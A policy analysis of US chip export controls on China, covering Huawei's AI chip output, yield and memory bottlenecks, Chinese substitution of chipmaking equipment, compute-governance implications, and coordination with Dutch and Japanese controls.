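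IFP estimates that Nvidia's production rose roughly fourfold, from 554,000 B300-equivalents in 2024 to 2.31 million in 2025. Demand for AI chips was rising everywhere, so a Chinese company such as Huawei may be falling further behind even if it doubles its output in a year.

### Large dies and few good ones

Each Ascend 950 contains two large dies (pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) that do the calculations, and it depends on SMIC for most of them. If defects fall at random, the share of working dies falls roughly exponentially as the dies get larger:

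$$Y = e^{-DA}$$

where $A$ is the area of the die and $D$ is the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres. If 70 percent of those work, the same defect rate would leave only 12 percent of dies working at 800 square millimetres, close to the largest size that a lithography machine can print.

This helps explain why the Ascend 950 is weaker than the 910C. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and at the defect rate in the example, 18 percent of such dies would work. Huawei shrank the dies in the 950 to about 400 square millimetres, and 35 percent of those would work. SMIC then has to process about 70 percent less silicon for each finished chip, so Huawei gets more than twice as much computing power from each wafer.

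Actual yields are uncertain. IFP cites reports of 5 to 20 percent for Ascend chips in 2025, and thinks that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B300, probably achieved 60 to 80 percent. It also estimates that the United States and its partners have 35 to 38 times as much capacity for advanced processors as China after adjusting for quality, and 170 or 180 times as much after also adjusting for yields.

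### How many of Huawei's chips came from TSMC?

Huawei got around SMIC's limits for a time by having dies made in Taiwan, even though American rules prohibited this. IFP reports that TSMC had made 2.9 million Ascend dies for Huawei by the end of 2024. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought about $500 million worth of TSMC's 7-nanometre wafers through another company, Sophgo.

The dies from TSMC could, in principle, have covered all the AI chips Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025, so Huawei's growth in that period doesn't necessarily show that China can make the dies itself. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 300,000 of the older 910B chips, which have one die each, and 610,000 of the 910C, which have two. Those chips contain about 1.5 million dies, and Huawei would have needed about 1.9 million if it lost a fifth of its chips in packaging.

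Nobody outside Huawei knows how many TSMC dies it used, and SMIC was certainly making some dies too. But when IFP wrote in October 2025, every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found a TSMC die and South Korean memory. IFP thought China might not yet have manufactured Huawei's AI chips in volume. Much of China's apparent success in replacing imports in 2025 therefore relied on a stock of foreign parts that Huawei had bought before the United States cut off its access to them.

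A rule requiring chipmakers like TSMC to check customers more carefully has made it harder for Huawei to do this again. Feith warned in June 2026 that another gap might still let Chinese designers order advanced chips from TSMC or Samsung. Rhodium Group notes that the November 2026 rule further restricted the designers' access. Some of the growth at other Chinese designers in 2026 may also have depended on foreign factories.

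### The shortage of high-bandwidth memory

By September 2025, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) had identified high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside the processor, as Huawei's bottleneck. Epoch AI agrees that in 2026 this memory limits output more than SMIC does.

China made almost no high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, when the United States restricted sales of it in December 2024. Chinese companies had prepared by importing about 13 million stacks in the months before the restriction took effect. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, the main Chinese memory maker, has begun production, but the Institute for Progress cites a forecast that it would make 2.2 million stacks in 2026, enough for about 275,000 of Huawei's 910C AI chips.

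Huawei has responded by dividing its new chip into two versions. An AI model answers a question in two stages. It first processes the whole question at once, which takes a lot of calculation, and then writes the answer a piece at a time, which takes a lot of reading from memory. The 950PR is for the first stage and probably uses a cheaper, slower kind of memory that CXMT already makes in quantity. The 950DT is for the second stage and gets the scarce high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 divides up as follows, with the last column worked out from the speed of each chip:

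| Chip | Number | Source of the memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Probably Chinese, not high-bandwidth | 380,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign, stockpiled or smuggled | 330,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese | 120,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Foreign, smuggled | 40,000 |

Chips with Chinese memory make up a little more than half of the computing power in this table. If SMIC made all the dies in those chips, Huawei's domestically made output would be about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI stresses that the mix is uncertain and calls its estimate of smuggled memory speculative.

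The forecast depends more on how much Huawei can produce once the foreign memory is gone. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT will raise its output of high-bandwidth memory from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it could then make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year, slightly more than in 2026 and about 1 percent of Nvidia's output. Huawei would depend much less on foreign suppliers but would not produce much more computing power. It could add chips with slower memory, as it did with the 950PR, though its published plans do not include any.

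By 2028 the main limit will have started to move from memory to processors. Huawei lacks Nvidia's access to TSMC's newest process nodes. Epoch AI expects the speed advantage of Nvidia's best chip to grow from about 7 times in 2026 to about 17 times in 2027. According to the Carnegie Endowment, under Huawei's own plans it would not match Nvidia's H200, released in March 2024, until late 2027.

Epoch AI also considered a very optimistic case for 2030, in which China makes 18 times as much high-bandwidth memory as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. Such a huge increase would confirm predictions that China would eventually build a large industry, but Huawei's output would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

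Huawei can make up for some of this by connecting more chips. Its largest planned system for 2026 links 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. But Nvidia's 72 chips can all exchange data at full speed, while messages between distant chips in Huawei's system have to share parts of the network. Each large system also takes thousands of chips, which China is short of.

### Do Chinese developers want Chinese chips?

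Leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described the shortage of advanced chips as the main constraint on their plans, according to Feith. Some earlier evidence pointed the other way. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, an interview from around the end of 2024, the historian Chris Miller said that renting AI chips reportedly cost less in China than in the United States, and that most large Chinese technology companies had not increased their spending on AI equipment the way Google and Microsoft had. He thought China might not be short of chips, or that demand might be lower than people assumed. Demand has clearly grown since then. Epoch AI finds that Chinese developers use more domestic chips but still turn to Nvidia when they can.

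The quality of Chinese AI models is weak evidence about the quality of Chinese chips, because developers trained most of those models on American chips. DeepSeek reportedly bought 20,000 of Nvidia's A100s before the controls and may also have had H800s, which Nvidia designed to fit under the 2022 limits. When DeepSeek tried to train a later model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that DeepSeek and the "Six Tigers", a group of start-ups that includes Kimi's developer Moonshot AI, kept close to the American frontier by using smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented abroad, and the outputs of American models. Lennart Heim, in the same interview as Miller, argued that a country with a severe overall shortage of chips can still train a leading model. Training one took around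 20,000 chips at the time, less than 1 percent of the number IDC counted in China in 2025. The shortage becomes a problem when millions of people want to use the model, or when researchers want to run many experiments. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, rate China and the large democracies as equal in AI models but call the democracies dominant in semiconductors.

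Software is part of the reason developers avoid Ascend chips. CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA, has existed since 2018, but Epoch AI considers it years behind. Software also provides some of the better evidence for a backfire. Critics of the controls expected Chinese companies to solve such problems together, and Epoch AI sees this beginning to happen. Developers who have to use Ascend chips find the faults, Huawei fixes them, and the next chip suits their models better. Huawei has also published much of CANN's code and designed the Ascend 950 to run programs more like CUDA does. These improvements are not yet enough for Huawei to replace Nvidia in training leading models, but they could make its chips more useful than their rated speed suggests.

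### Why does Beijing turn down American chips?

Huang and others argue that selling chips to China keeps the country dependent on American technology. But in autumn 2025, after Washington had agreed to license the H20, Chinese regulators banned companies from buying it and the RTX Pro 6000D, another weakened Nvidia chip. IFP suggested that Beijing may have wanted to create demand for domestic chips, or may have been holding out for a better American offer, since Washington was then considering selling a reduced version of the B300.

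IFP expected the restrictions to end soon or shrink, because Chinese factories could not supply enough chips to replace the imports. Washington made a better offer that December, when it decided to allow sales of the H200. According to Feith, China had still not received any by April 2026. He thought that some officials in Beijing wanted to force developers to use Huawei's chips, while others were waiting for Blackwell chips or already getting better ones through smuggling and foreign data centres. American licensing conditions were also fairly strict and may have contributed to the delay.

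Beijing's import restrictions have lasted in some form. 劉 (2026), in *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強*, reported in October that Chinese companies still needed their government's approval to import Nvidia chips that American rules allow. Nvidia nevertheless shipped 678,000 chips to China in the first half of the year, so Beijing is limiting imports, not blocking them.

China's delay in accepting H200s deprives its developers of a lot of computing power. The Effective Altruism Forum post considered sales of 700,000 to 900,000 H200s, around twice CNAS's average estimate of Huawei's output for 2026. The Chinese government must put a high value on having its own chip industry, or expect to get the computing power some other way.

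Huawei's limited output also weakens the claim that selling Nvidia chips to China keeps it dependent on them. An Nvidia sale holds Huawei back only if the buyer is free to choose Nvidia and Huawei is left with a chip it would otherwise have sold. Beijing can take away that choice by telling companies what to buy. It is also doubtful that Huawei is left with unsold chips, because it seems to be selling roughly everything it can make, with production limited by the supply of memory and working dies. Under those conditions, an extra Nvidia chip adds to China's computing power and takes little from Huawei.

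Nvidia's sales to China could still slow Huawei down through software, because developers with enough Nvidia chips have little reason to struggle with Huawei's CANN. The sales would also matter more if Chinese factories overcame their limits and Huawei began to compete for customers. Huang's argument may therefore become stronger towards 2030, when Epoch AI expects China to make much more memory, but only if Beijing lets companies choose which chips to buy.

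It is harder to say whether the controls made Beijing so determined. Feith argues that they did not, because China built strong industries in solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without facing comparable American export controls. Those examples show that China did not need the controls to pursue self-sufficiency, but the controls may still have made it try harder. Washington's reversals over the H20 in 2025 also gave Chinese officials a good reason to distrust the supply of American chips.

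### Rhodium's scenarios for 2030

In December 2026 Rhodium Group estimated how the gap in computing power might change under two American policies. It compared all the AI computing power installed in the United States with all that Chinese companies can use, including foreign chips and chips they rent abroad. This gives a much smaller gap than the comparisons of annual production, because it counts the American chips that China already has.

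In the first scenario, President Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American computing power through large US cloud providers. The gap peaks at 7 times in 2027 and then shrinks. In the second, the United States ends H200 sales and enforces its rules against smuggling and remote access, which doubles the gap in 2027 from 6 times to 12. What happens after that depends mostly on whether Chinese chip production expands slowly or quickly:

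| American policy | Gap in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Deal on rented computing power | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

Rhodium Group thinks Washington will most likely muddle along between the two policies, because fear of Chinese retaliation and changes in who has influence in the White House will keep it from committing to either.

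These numbers allow a rough test of the backfire argument. Suppose the critics are right that strict enforcement makes Chinese production grow quickly, while a deal would have kept it slow. The United States would then be 5 times ahead in 2030 under either policy, but strict enforcement would have given it a larger lead in the years before. On this measure, the controls would backfire by 2030 only if they sped up Chinese production by more than the difference between Rhodium Group's slow and fast cases.

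However, Washington would be better off after 2030 with a deal and slow growth, because China would still depend on computing power that the United States could cut off. Under strict enforcement and fast growth, China would have its own factories and could keep closing the gap whatever Washington did. The harm to the United States would depend on whether China could keep expanding those factories without foreign machines.

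## Have American and allied firms lost their hold on the supply chain?

American and allied firms have lost some of their hold. Chinese toolmakers now sell etching and deposition machines in volume to Chinese fabs, and American toolmakers have lost orders there. But as far as outsiders can tell, every fab that makes advanced processors still depends on foreign lithography machines, and Chinese designers of advanced chips still use Western software.

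Critics expected the chokepoints to weaken over time in two ways. Chinese firms would replace foreign machines with their own, or foreign firms would design out American parts so that they could sell to China without US permission. The United States and its allies would all lose leverage if China made its own machines, but if a Japanese company removed its American parts, only the United States would lose the power to block sales, because Japan could still refuse an export licence.

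The Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* argues that "chokepoint" has no clear definition and that some experts use it for any leading position. American firms held such a position in dry etching machines in 2024, with 59 percent of the world market, but Japanese firms had another 29 percent, so Washington could not cut China off alone.

### Removing the American parts

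US export rules generally reach a machine made abroad if controlled American content makes up more than 25 percent of its value. Suppose a Japanese machine sells for $10 million and contains $3 million worth of controlled American parts. If its maker replaces $600,000 worth of them with non-American parts, the American share falls from 30 percent to 24 percent and the 25 percent rule no longer applies. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-a-Mole* points out that Washington can also claim control over equipment with any American content. BIS did this for some equipment in December 2024, but it exempted Japan and the Netherlands, among others, so the 25 percent threshold still matters to their toolmakers.

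American companies avoided some export controls by building more of their machines abroad. In CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, Gregory Allen compared the China sales of the three largest American toolmakers (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) with the value of chipmaking equipment shipped there from the United States. Sales were 1.1 times exports in 2016, 1.5 times in 2020 and 3.1 times in 2024, when roughly two thirds of what the companies sold to China came from factories outside the United States. The October 2022 controls made building abroad less useful for supplying advanced fabs, because the limits on US persons cover American companies wherever they build. The companies could still sell largely freely to fabs that make older chips.

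Chinese customs data show the same shift. According to a Nikkei Asia analysis reported in *China Loads Up On US Chip Tools Via Southeast Asia*, China's direct imports of chipmaking equipment from the United States fell 34 percent in 2025 to about $2 billion, the lowest since 2017. Imports from Singapore rose to $5.7 billion, and those from Malaysia more than doubled to $3.4 billion. American toolmakers have factories in both countries, so trade figures are a poor measure of whether American technology is being designed out. Klement (2026), in *The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties*, cites a European Commission study and concludes that the controls merely redirected American companies' profits to other countries. But some of the equipment China imported from those countries must have come from American companies' own factories.

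CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, by Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell, cites a 2025 study in which American toolmakers said Chinese chipmakers were designing out their equipment. The toolmakers' sales in China were often still rising, but much more slowly than they would have otherwise. Industry sources told Allen that Chinese customers were asking foreign suppliers to ship from outside the United States and keep US citizens out of their supply chains. One Japanese executive planned duplicate supply chains, one for each bloc.

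This is evidence that buyers avoid American suppliers, which is a smaller change than building an advanced fab without American technology. Sheehan cited estimates that such a fab might take four to six years to build. After four years, none is publicly known, so his forecast remains unresolved.

### What happened to American satellites?

Sheehan cited the satellite industry as a precedent for designing out. The American share of world satellite exports fell from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent a decade later. Washington loosened its export rules on commercial communications satellites in 1996, but in March 1999 Congress put them back under the licensing rules for weapons. People usually blame the 1999 restrictions for the decline, but some of it may have come in the roughly four years before they took effect. Demand for satellites also slumped after the telecoms crash of 2000 and 2001,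 and in a market with a small number of large orders, a handful of contracts can change the percentages a lot.

Companies did design out American parts, though. The European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space sold satellites that it advertised as free of restricted American parts, so that customers could launch them on Chinese rockets. It dropped the product after learning that some of the American components had been restricted all along. The restrictions probably explain part of the fall, but we can't tell how much from Sheehan's two figures.

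The satellite precedent also fits some chipmaking machines better than others. Satellite buyers could turn to European companies that already made complete satellites, and a fab that wants etching machines can turn to Tokyo Electron in Japan. But it has far fewer alternatives to KLA's most advanced inspection machines.

### How much equipment do Chinese fabs buy at home?

Chinese toolmakers have clearly gained share in their home market, but estimates of that share differ. Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* (2026) puts it at 8 percent in 2021 and 23 percent in 2025. Allen calculated 9.6 percent for 2023, while the research firm Bernstein estimated 15 percent. *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment* (van Gerven, 2026) cites higher figures from the China Semiconductor Industry Association, 25 percent in 2024 and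 35 percent in 2025. The association has more reason than Yole Group to emphasise progress.

Yole Group expects Chinese companies to hold 39 percent of the market by 2030. Their share would grow by about 3 percentage points a year, slightly slower than the nearly 4 points a year since 2021, and foreign companies would still hold most of the market.

The Chinese government was aiming for this long before the controls. Allen lists the targets that it published in 2015:

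- half of the equipment for the 90 to 32-nanometre nodes to be Chinese by 2020
- 30 percent of the equipment for the 20 to 14-nanometre nodes to be Chinese by 2025
- Chinese immersion DUV machines by 2025
- Chinese EUV machines by 2030

On Allen's list, China's 30 percent target applies to equipment for relatively advanced chips. Shivakumar and colleagues write that China has beaten the target, but they rely on the industry association's figure of 35 percent for 2025, which covers equipment of every kind. They also think the gains probably came mostly from machines for older chips.

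Beijing has since added an unpublished rule. According to Reuters' *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025), companies that want approval to build or expand a fab must show through procurement tenders that at least half of the equipment will be Chinese. Officials usually reject applications that fall short, but they are more lenient about advanced production lines, where Chinese equipment isn't fully available. TrendForce (2026) reports a further goal of 70 percent by 2027 for equipment that makes older types of chip.

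The rule leads fabs to choose Chinese machines even when they could legally buy foreign ones. A former employee of Naura, China's largest toolmaker, told Reuters that SMIC used to prefer American equipment and "would not really give Chinese firms a chance", but that this changed when the American restrictions left the fabs no choice. Allen cites a report that the memory chipmaker YMTC began removing American technology from its supply chain in 2019, before any significant US controls applied to it, with 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers working on this full time.

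### Which chokepoints still hold?

Chinese companies have replaced foreign suppliers to very different degrees:

| Chokepoint | Chinese products for older chips | Chinese products for advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Etching and deposition | In volume production | In volume for memory; on trial for 7 nm processors |
| Inspection | In use, gaining slowly | Largely absent |
| Immersion DUV lithography | On trial | Absent |
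| EUV lithography | Not needed | A reported prototype |
| Equipment parts | Some in use | Some in use, others on trial |
| Design software | In use, with a very small share | Largely absent |
| AI software (rivals to CUDA) | Not relevant | In use, but behind Nvidia's |

**Etching and deposition.** Georgetown's CSET analysed the revenue that toolmakers worldwide report to TechInsights and found that Chinese firms' share of the dry etching market rose from 2 percent in 2019 to 11 percent in 2024. Their share of deposition rose from 2 percent to 7 percent, while American firms still had 61 percent. In atomic layer deposition, which builds up a film one layer of atoms at a time and matters most for advanced chips, Chinese firms had less than 1 percent. Their share grew fastest in the simpler machines that polish wafers flat, from 1.5 percent in 2022 to almost 11 percent in 2023.

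These are shares of the world market, and Chinese toolmakers sell mostly at home. In China, they supplied more than 40 percent of etching and deposition equipment in 2025, according to the industry association. AMEC, the second large Chinese etching company, had installed more than 5,000 etching chambers by the end of 2024. China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026) reports that the company had more than 8,800 chambers of all kinds on over 220 production lines by June 2026.

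Advanced processors are harder to make with Chinese tools. In December 2025, sources told Reuters that Naura had recently put its etching machines into use at 14 nanometres and was testing them on SMIC's 7-nanometre line. If those tests succeed, the effect on American and allied suppliers could be large, because SMIC's repeated DUV exposures require a lot of extra etching and deposition.

**Inspection equipment** is not among the types in which CSET found Chinese gains between 2019 and 2024. Yole Group says that Chinese fabs still depend on foreign vendors for high-end inspection, and in September Financial News (2026) still described a significant technological gap. Without good inspection, a fab struggles to find which of its hundreds of steps is ruining chips, so this weakness may also be lowering the yields of SMIC's AI chips.

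**DUV lithography.** In 2022 Chinese fabs had to buy immersion machines from ASML or Japan's Nikon. SMEE, a state-backed lithography company in Shanghai, was due to finish an immersion machine for 28-nanometre chips that year. According to *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), an American Affairs article by the analyst Paul Triolo, the machine was about three years late, and the first one reached SMIC in the summer of 2025. SMIC is also testing a machine from Yuliangsheng, a newer company half owned by the Huawei-linked toolmaker SiCarrier. MERICS, a Berlin think tank, dates SMIC's test of a Chinese immersion machine to September 2025.

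A fab testing a lithography machine checks whether it prints accurately enough, and breaks down rarely enough, for a production line. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC founder and AMEC CEO urge Chinese fabs to test domestic chip tools* reports that SMIC probably wants to use Yuliangsheng's machine for 28-nanometre production in 2027, and that chips below 10 nanometres made with purely Chinese lithography are unlikely before 2030.

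Reuters found that state-affiliated buyers placed a record 421 orders for Chinese lithography machines and parts in 2025, worth about 850 million yuan. That averages 2 million yuan (under $300,000) per order. An immersion machine costs tens of millions of dollars, so most of these orders must have been for parts or much simpler equipment.

**EUV lithography.** No Chinese fab had one of ASML's EUV machines in 2022. The Decoder reports that scientists in Shenzhen completed a prototype in early 2025, which former ASML engineers assembled from second-hand parts. Triolo thinks the team has very probably produced EUV light, but the industry observers he consulted had seen no independent proof.

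A working EUV machine has to do more than produce the light. In the most advanced Chinese design, as in ASML's, lasers hit molten tin to make the light, and mirrors carry it to the wafer. The tin contaminates the mirrors, which have to stay clean and precisely aligned through long production runs. Even a finished Chinese machine would run into other chokepoints, because the fab also needs light-sensitive coatings that work at this wavelength and nearly flawless masks, the plates that hold the pattern. Intel-owned IMS Nanofabrication and Japan's NuFlare lead in the machines that write these masks, and no Chinese company is known to have a proven equivalent.

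The Reuters report that revealed the prototype suggested that a machine would not be ready for mass production before 2030. Triolo thinks it could come sooner. In his best case, which he calls speculative, Huawei's network of suppliers makes small numbers of chips below 5 nanometres in 2027. But he thinks Huawei's current plans best fit a scenario in which EUV is not ready for production by 2030.

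The October 2022 ban on parts gave Chinese companies a reason to make spares for the American machines they already owned. Naura developed electrostatic chucks, which hold a wafer in place during processing, to replace worn ones in machines that Lam could no longer service. More demanding parts are still being tested in the new DUV machines, which reportedly have a Chinese laser and a Chinese stage to move the wafer. Triolo warns that outsiders cannot verify how much of such a machine is Chinese. A machine built in China can still depend on foreign suppliers, as the EUV prototype does with its salvaged ASML parts.

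**Design software.** Bresnick and Sher put China's share of this market at less than 1 percent in 2022. Triolo reports that by early 2026 Chinese software had made only very small inroads, mostly for older types of chip, and that companies working at or near the leading edge still used Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens. China still has no good substitute for this foreign software, but the United States can't reliably cut off access to it. By Triolo's account, most Chinese designers can buy it legally, and blacklisted ones such as Huawei's HiSilicon seem to get source code, updates and support through a thriving secondary market.

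Nvidia's CUDA software keeps customers because it is hard to switch away from, so it was never a chokepoint in quite the same sense. In January 2026 the AI company Zhipu and the state-owned China Telecom both said they had trained advanced models using only Huawei's chips and software. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* argues that Chinese companies increasingly design products for Chinese hardware from the start. If that continues, Nvidia could lose some of them for good, even if Washington lifted every restriction. Triolo, who is generally optimistic about Chinese chipmaking, did not expect a real move away from CUDA in 2026.

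### Foreign toolmakers' sales in China

China is still a major market for the foreign toolmakers it wants to replace. ASML earned 29.1 percent of its 2025 revenue there and Tokyo Electron more than 40 percent, according to index.vn's *China's imports of semiconductor manufacturing equipment rise from Southeast Asia*. Allen found that the combined Chinese revenue of Applied Materials, Lam and KLA grew faster than their revenue elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024, though the 2024 figure is an estimate. Silverado's *China’s Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment (SME) Imports Hit Record Levels in 2025* (2026) shows that China's total equipment imports kept growing after 2024. Because the whole market was expanding, foreign sales rose even as Chinese toolmakers gained share.

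These sales are good evidence that Chinese fabs still want foreign machines, but weaker evidence that they will keep needing them, because many of the purchases were for stockpiling. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and another Dutch toolmaker, ASM, told investors that Chinese customers would probably soon buy less because they were struggling to "digest" what they had already bought. A fab with stored machines could keep expanding for a time after a ban, but it would still need spare parts and maintenance.

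### Did the controls remove the chokepoints?

TechRadar's September 2026 article *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* summarises a South China Morning Post report on data from Morgan Stanley. The bank sorted 229 companies that listed on Shanghai's Star Market between 2022 and 2026 by what they do. Fewer than one in ten of the 2022 listings were working on a technology for which China depends on foreigners. In 2026 the share was about one in five, or 21 companies, and 19 of those were closely tied to chips. Morgan Stanley also estimated that about 60 percent of the 2026 listings contributed to supply-chain self-sufficiency in a broader sense, up from 41 percent in 2022.

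The listings show where Chinese investors are putting their money, but not whether any of the 21 companies has a product as good as the foreign one, or whether fabs are buying it. A company working on EUV mirrors would be counted even if its mirrors didn't work. Chinese regulators also influence the mix by deciding which companies can list. TechRadar adds that China might no longer need American hardware if the restrictions ended overnight, but the listings don't support that, and Chinese developers' continuing demand for Nvidia chips contradicts it.

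*America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (Khalid, 2026) cites a US-China Business Council survey in which 82 percent of member firms with delayed export licences said that a Chinese or other non-American supplier could take the order. The survey is similarly weak evidence, because the Council represents companies that want to export more, the answers covered more than chips, and the substitutes may be worse than the American products.

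Triolo makes a stronger case because he describes how the chokepoints are weakening. American controls forced YMTC and the memory maker CXMT to stop buying American equipment, so AMEC and Naura gained experience on real production lines years earlier than they otherwise would have, and used it to improve their machines. He expects the improvements to spread from memory to processors. This is the co-engineering that Sheehan worried about. Triolo predicts that by 2028 half the equipment in every new Chinese fab could be Chinese-made, even without government support, which he thinks nobody would have believed in 2022.

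His evidence is mostly conversations with unnamed industry insiders, so it is hard to check. He reports, for instance, that YMTC has a fully domestic line for advanced storage chips. This claim presumably excludes lithography, since he also describes Chinese immersion machines as still on trial. He declares that the chokepoint strategy has failed, but writes that the day when Chinese firms are entirely free of American technology is "still quite distant".

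Triolo and Allen disagree most sharply about what would happen if the United States relaxed its controls on equipment. Triolo thinks this is the only way left to slow Chinese toolmakers, because fabs would go back to better American machines. Allen thinks no American policy would persuade China to stop replacing those machines. Beijing's 50 percent rule supports Allen for older types of chip, because it reserves half of the equipment in each new fab for Chinese suppliers whatever Washington allows. Triolo's argument is more plausible for advanced production lines, where officials apply the rule loosely and fabs still have reason to prefer foreign machines. But the controls were meant to hold back those lines, so Washington would be giving up its main aim in order to protect American toolmakers' position.

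### Which plans for governing AI need a monopoly?

Some proposals for compute governance rely on refusing to supply chips. Heim suggests exporting only to countries that enforce safety standards, and Khan proposes cutting off developers who act unsafely. Rhodium Group describes a newer version, in which Anthropic and others argue that the United States can accept a slowdown in its own frontier AI development only if it slows China's at the same time. All of these proposals require the United States and its allies to have a near-monopoly on either AI chips or the machines that make them.

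By one measure, American and allied firms have kept their hold. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which attributes 96 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 to chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. But as Heim pointed out, a country that is short of chips overall can still have enough to train a leading model. Even if a training run now takes ten times as many chips as it did at the end of 2024, the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026 could be enough for several runs, if Huawei's software is good enough. So refusing to sell chips to China can no longer guarantee that it won't train a leading model.

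Other proposals only require counting the chips. A registry of large owners, or a treaty under which governments declare their biggest data centres and admit inspectors, could cover Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's. Such plans need producers that are few and identifiable, but these can be in any country whose government takes part. China's progress makes Beijing's participation essential, because a registry run by Washington and its allies would miss every chip made in China. Counting those chips should be feasible in principle, since SMIC makes most of China's advanced processors and CXMT most of its high-bandwidth memory.

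Secrecy could be a bigger obstacle than the number of producers. Huawei is building its own fabs, and Triolo says outsiders can see far less of them than of SMIC, a listed company. The Chinese industry association has advised its members to be careful when talking to foreigners. A company that expects Washington to blacklist its suppliers has good reason to hide them, so the controls may have made Chinese production harder to count even where they kept it small. American chips are also hard to track. In November 2026 the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers.

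Safeguards built into chips, such as a function that reports a chip's location, do not require a full monopoly. Nvidia could include such a function, and Chinese buyers would accept it as long as Huawei's chips were sufficiently worse. As Huawei's chips improve, buyers would accept fewer safeguards, unless Beijing required Huawei to build in the same ones.

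## Did the controls divide the United States from its allies?

The Netherlands and Japan put their own restrictions on chipmaking equipment within a year of the October 2022 controls, so the early split that critics feared did not happen. The United States and its allies did not quarrel openly until 2026, when the US Congress took up a bill that would force allies to tighten their restrictions much further.

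Critics expected allied governments to resent rules that the United States wrote alone but applied to their companies. They also expected those companies to sell China whatever American firms no longer could. In late 2022, CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* relayed a warning from industry that Chinese buyers would "revise their shopping lists". US officials had talked to allies earlier that year but admitted they had no commitments from any of them. An article in Time called the policy a major diplomatic gamble, because if other countries took over the lost sales, American industry would suffer badly and China might fall behind by only a few months.

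Emily Kilcrease, a former US trade and security official, gave a more detailed version in a January 2023 CNAS article on winning allied support. She thought the main obstacle was that nobody knew how far Washington would take the new strategy. The Biden administration had also called biotechnology, quantum computing and clean energy fundamental to national security. Equally strict rules in all those fields would almost certainly cause a broad technological break with China, the largest trading partner of several Asian allies. Some of these allies were already angry about American subsidies that favoured US makers of electric cars.

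Kilcrease advised Washington to accept Dutch and Japanese controls that were narrower than its own. The US rules stopped American firms from sending even pencils to an advanced Chinese fab. She thought a deal that blocked more Dutch and Japanese machines would be "a clear win", even if the two countries' firms could still ship items like pencils. She also wanted Washington to exempt countries with similar controls from its foreign direct product rules, as it had exempted 37 countries when it restricted exports to Russia. In her view, the worst outcome would be for the talks to fail and for Washington to apply the foreign direct product rules to allied toolmakers.

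### What the Netherlands and Japan agreed to

The Netherlands and Japan reportedly reached an understanding with the United States in early 2023. Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, explain how each turned it into national rules. Neither government could use the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international forum for such controls, because it needs every member's consent and Russia is a member. The Netherlands relied on an EU provision that lets member states restrict exports on public security or human rights grounds. In June 2023 it used this provision to require licences for chipmaking equipment that companies had been free to export. Japan did the same for 23 types of equipment under a 1949 trade law. Allied law turned out to be a less serious obstacle than Kilcrease had expected.

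Japan's rules took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September. At first the Dutch rules covered only some of ASML's DUV machines. *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports that the Dutch government added the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i in September 2024. This mattered because fabs can use these machines to make restricted chips as well as permitted ones.

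Both countries still stopped well short of the American rules:

| Type of control | United States | Netherlands and Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for listed machines | Yes, with rules aimed at China | Yes, without naming China |
| Blacklist of Chinese chip companies | Yes | None made public |
| Licences for any item that helps an advanced Chinese fab | Yes | No; such rules mostly concern weapons and military uses |
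| Limits on citizens working at those fabs | Yes | No |
| Control over goods made abroad | Yes, under the foreign direct product rule | No real equivalent |

A Dutch engineer could therefore stay at an advanced Chinese fab after an American colleague had to leave. A Japanese toolmaker needed no licence from Tokyo to sell SMIC a machine outside the 23 types that Japan controlled, although American law might still apply if the machine contained American parts.

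In July 2025 the magazine *War on the Rocks* asked Kilcrease to look back at her forecast. In *Choking on Export Controls?* (2025), she called the agreement a political success because three governments had imposed joint controls in peacetime to deal with a problem specific to China. She credited persistent diplomacy, long technical talks and the goodwill built up by cooperating against Russia. But she called it "a single tactical victory" and pointed out that Japan and the Netherlands had never matched every American rule, including the one on citizens. Her standard had risen somewhat since 2023, when she said that even a mostly symbolic deal would be valuable.

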